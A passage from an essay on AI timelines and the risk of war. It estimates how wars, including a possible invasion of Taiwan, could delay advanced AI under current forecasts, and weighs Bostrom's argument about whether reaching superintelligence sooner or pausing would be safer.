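The war step depends heavily on when AI would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed it would arrive near the end of their period, and advised anyone who expected it within five or ten years to substantially reduce the chances of derailment. A 40% risk of war over about 20 years is roughly 2.6% a year, or 5% over two years. If three quarters of those wars would seriously delay AI, the chance of avoiding derailment is about 96% over two years, compared with 70% over the full 20.

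### What difference does it make to current forecasts?

Current forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century. In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, but they did not mention war.

The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, expects a much longer wait. Assuming that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100, the median superforecaster expects this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

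The panel's condition differs from the 2011 survey's. It excludes disasters that keep AI from arriving this century, but not shorter interruptions. A panellist who thought a war might halt progress for 20 years should already have given a later date, so correcting the panel's dates for every possible war would count some of the risk twice.

The next table ignores that problem and applies the same yearly risks to each date. For Taiwan it uses 4%, the lower end of the invasion estimates:

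| Forecast | Years away | Very large war first (1% a year) | Halt first (0.1% a year) | Invasion of Taiwan first (4% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, end of 2027 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, 2047 | 20 | 18% | 2% | 55% |
| Experts, 2050 | 23 | 21% | 2% | 60% |

The earliest forecast should change very little. The middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give is a 50% chance of advanced AI by the end of 2027. If any invasion of Taiwan that year were certain to delay AI beyond it, the chance would fall to 48%. The real reduction should be smaller, because AI companies could keep working with the chips they already have, and an invasion late in the year would have little time to affect them.

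A 55% chance of losing three years would delay the panel's dates by about 20 months on average. That estimate is probably too high, because nobody can know whether the risk of war over Taiwan will stay at 4% a year for two decades. TSMC and its competitors are also building chip factories in other countries, so an invasion in 2040 would probably slow AI progress less than one next year.

Both corrections are small compared with the 20-year gap between the two groups. Recent forecasting errors give some reason to discount the panel's late dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. But 18 months is a short period, and forecasters who underestimate progress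 over that time can still be right about the last steps to advanced AI.

Some people who expect fast progress also doubt the 2027 forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but objects that this is weak evidence of how soon AI will match top experts in other fields. Progress in those fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the recent acceleration. If so, losing the supply of new chips would slow research more than the acceleration alone suggests.

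Forecasters also change their minds quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report now implies. The median date in Grace's survey moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, a larger change than any plausible correction for war.

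### What if war becomes more likely as AI gets closer?

So far the calculation has assumed that the risk of war stays constant. It may rise as advanced AI approaches and governments come to fear their rivals' AI. If the risk changes from year to year, the formula needs the sum of the yearly rates:

chance = 1 − e^(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ))

Suppose the yearly risk of a very large war is normally 1% but rises to 5% in the last two years before advanced AI would arrive:

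- If AI is 40 years away, the rates add up to 0.48 (38 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.05), and the chance of war rises from 33% to 38%.
- If AI is two years away, they add up to 0.10, and the chance rises from 2% to almost 10%.

A shorter wait for advanced AI therefore reduces the ordinary risk of war in the meantime, but not the risk of war that AI itself creates. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2028 should give less weight to the average risk of war over the past two centuries and more to how China, Russia and the United States will behave over the next two years.

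The 5% annual chance of war is a guess and may well be too high, since governments could turn to sabotage instead. If progress is as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect, governments might not notice in time that advanced AI was close. Even 5% a year would change a two-year forecast only modestly. If one war in ten halted progress, the chance of a halt over those two years would be about 1%.

### Would it be safer to get there sooner?

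In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examined the argument that reaching advanced AI sooner might be safer because every year of waiting carries a risk of war. He distinguished state risks, which grow with the time spent in a situation, from step risks, which come from making a transition. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, because the danger continues for as long as hostile countries keep large arsenals. The transition to superintelligence carries a step risk, which depends much more on how people make the transition than on how long they take, so making it twice as fast wouldn't halve the danger.

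The case for speed is that superintelligence, if it went well, could greatly reduce the state risks. It might help governments settle disputes and verify disarmament, or help people defend themselves against dangerous replicators. If the nuclear experts' estimate of 0.25% a year is right, waiting 20 years for that help would mean about a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

The reply is that haste could make the transition itself more dangerous. Developers who hurry have less time to work out how to control their systems and to test them. Waiting another year is worthwhile if:

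reduction in the risk of the transition > *h* × (harm from the war / harm from a failed transition)

If a nuclear catastrophe and a failed transition to advanced AI were equally bad, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of a failed transition by more than 0.25 percentage points. For somebody who thinks the transition has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, that is a fortieth of the risk. The threshold would be lower if a failed transition could be permanent, since humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war. If the war were a tenth as bad, the threshold would be 0.025 points.

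Bostrom similarly concluded that waiting a decade would add little risk and might allow much better preparation, because he thought an existential catastrophe was very unlikely in that time if technology stayed as it was. Lifland and colleagues now argue for delay more urgently. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

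This argument for waiting is convincing while the yearly risk of war is low, a condition Bostrom himself attached, but the risk might not be low just before advanced AI arrives. Suppose the United States and China paused at that point, each suspecting the other of continuing in secret. If that raised the risk of nuclear war to 5% a year, and the war was a tenth as bad as a failed transition, a year's pause would have to reduce the risk of a failed transition by half a percentage point to be worthwhile. That may still be achievable, but it is 20 times the reduction needed before. A pause would be safer if each country could check that the other was keeping to it, because neither would then have as much reason to attack.
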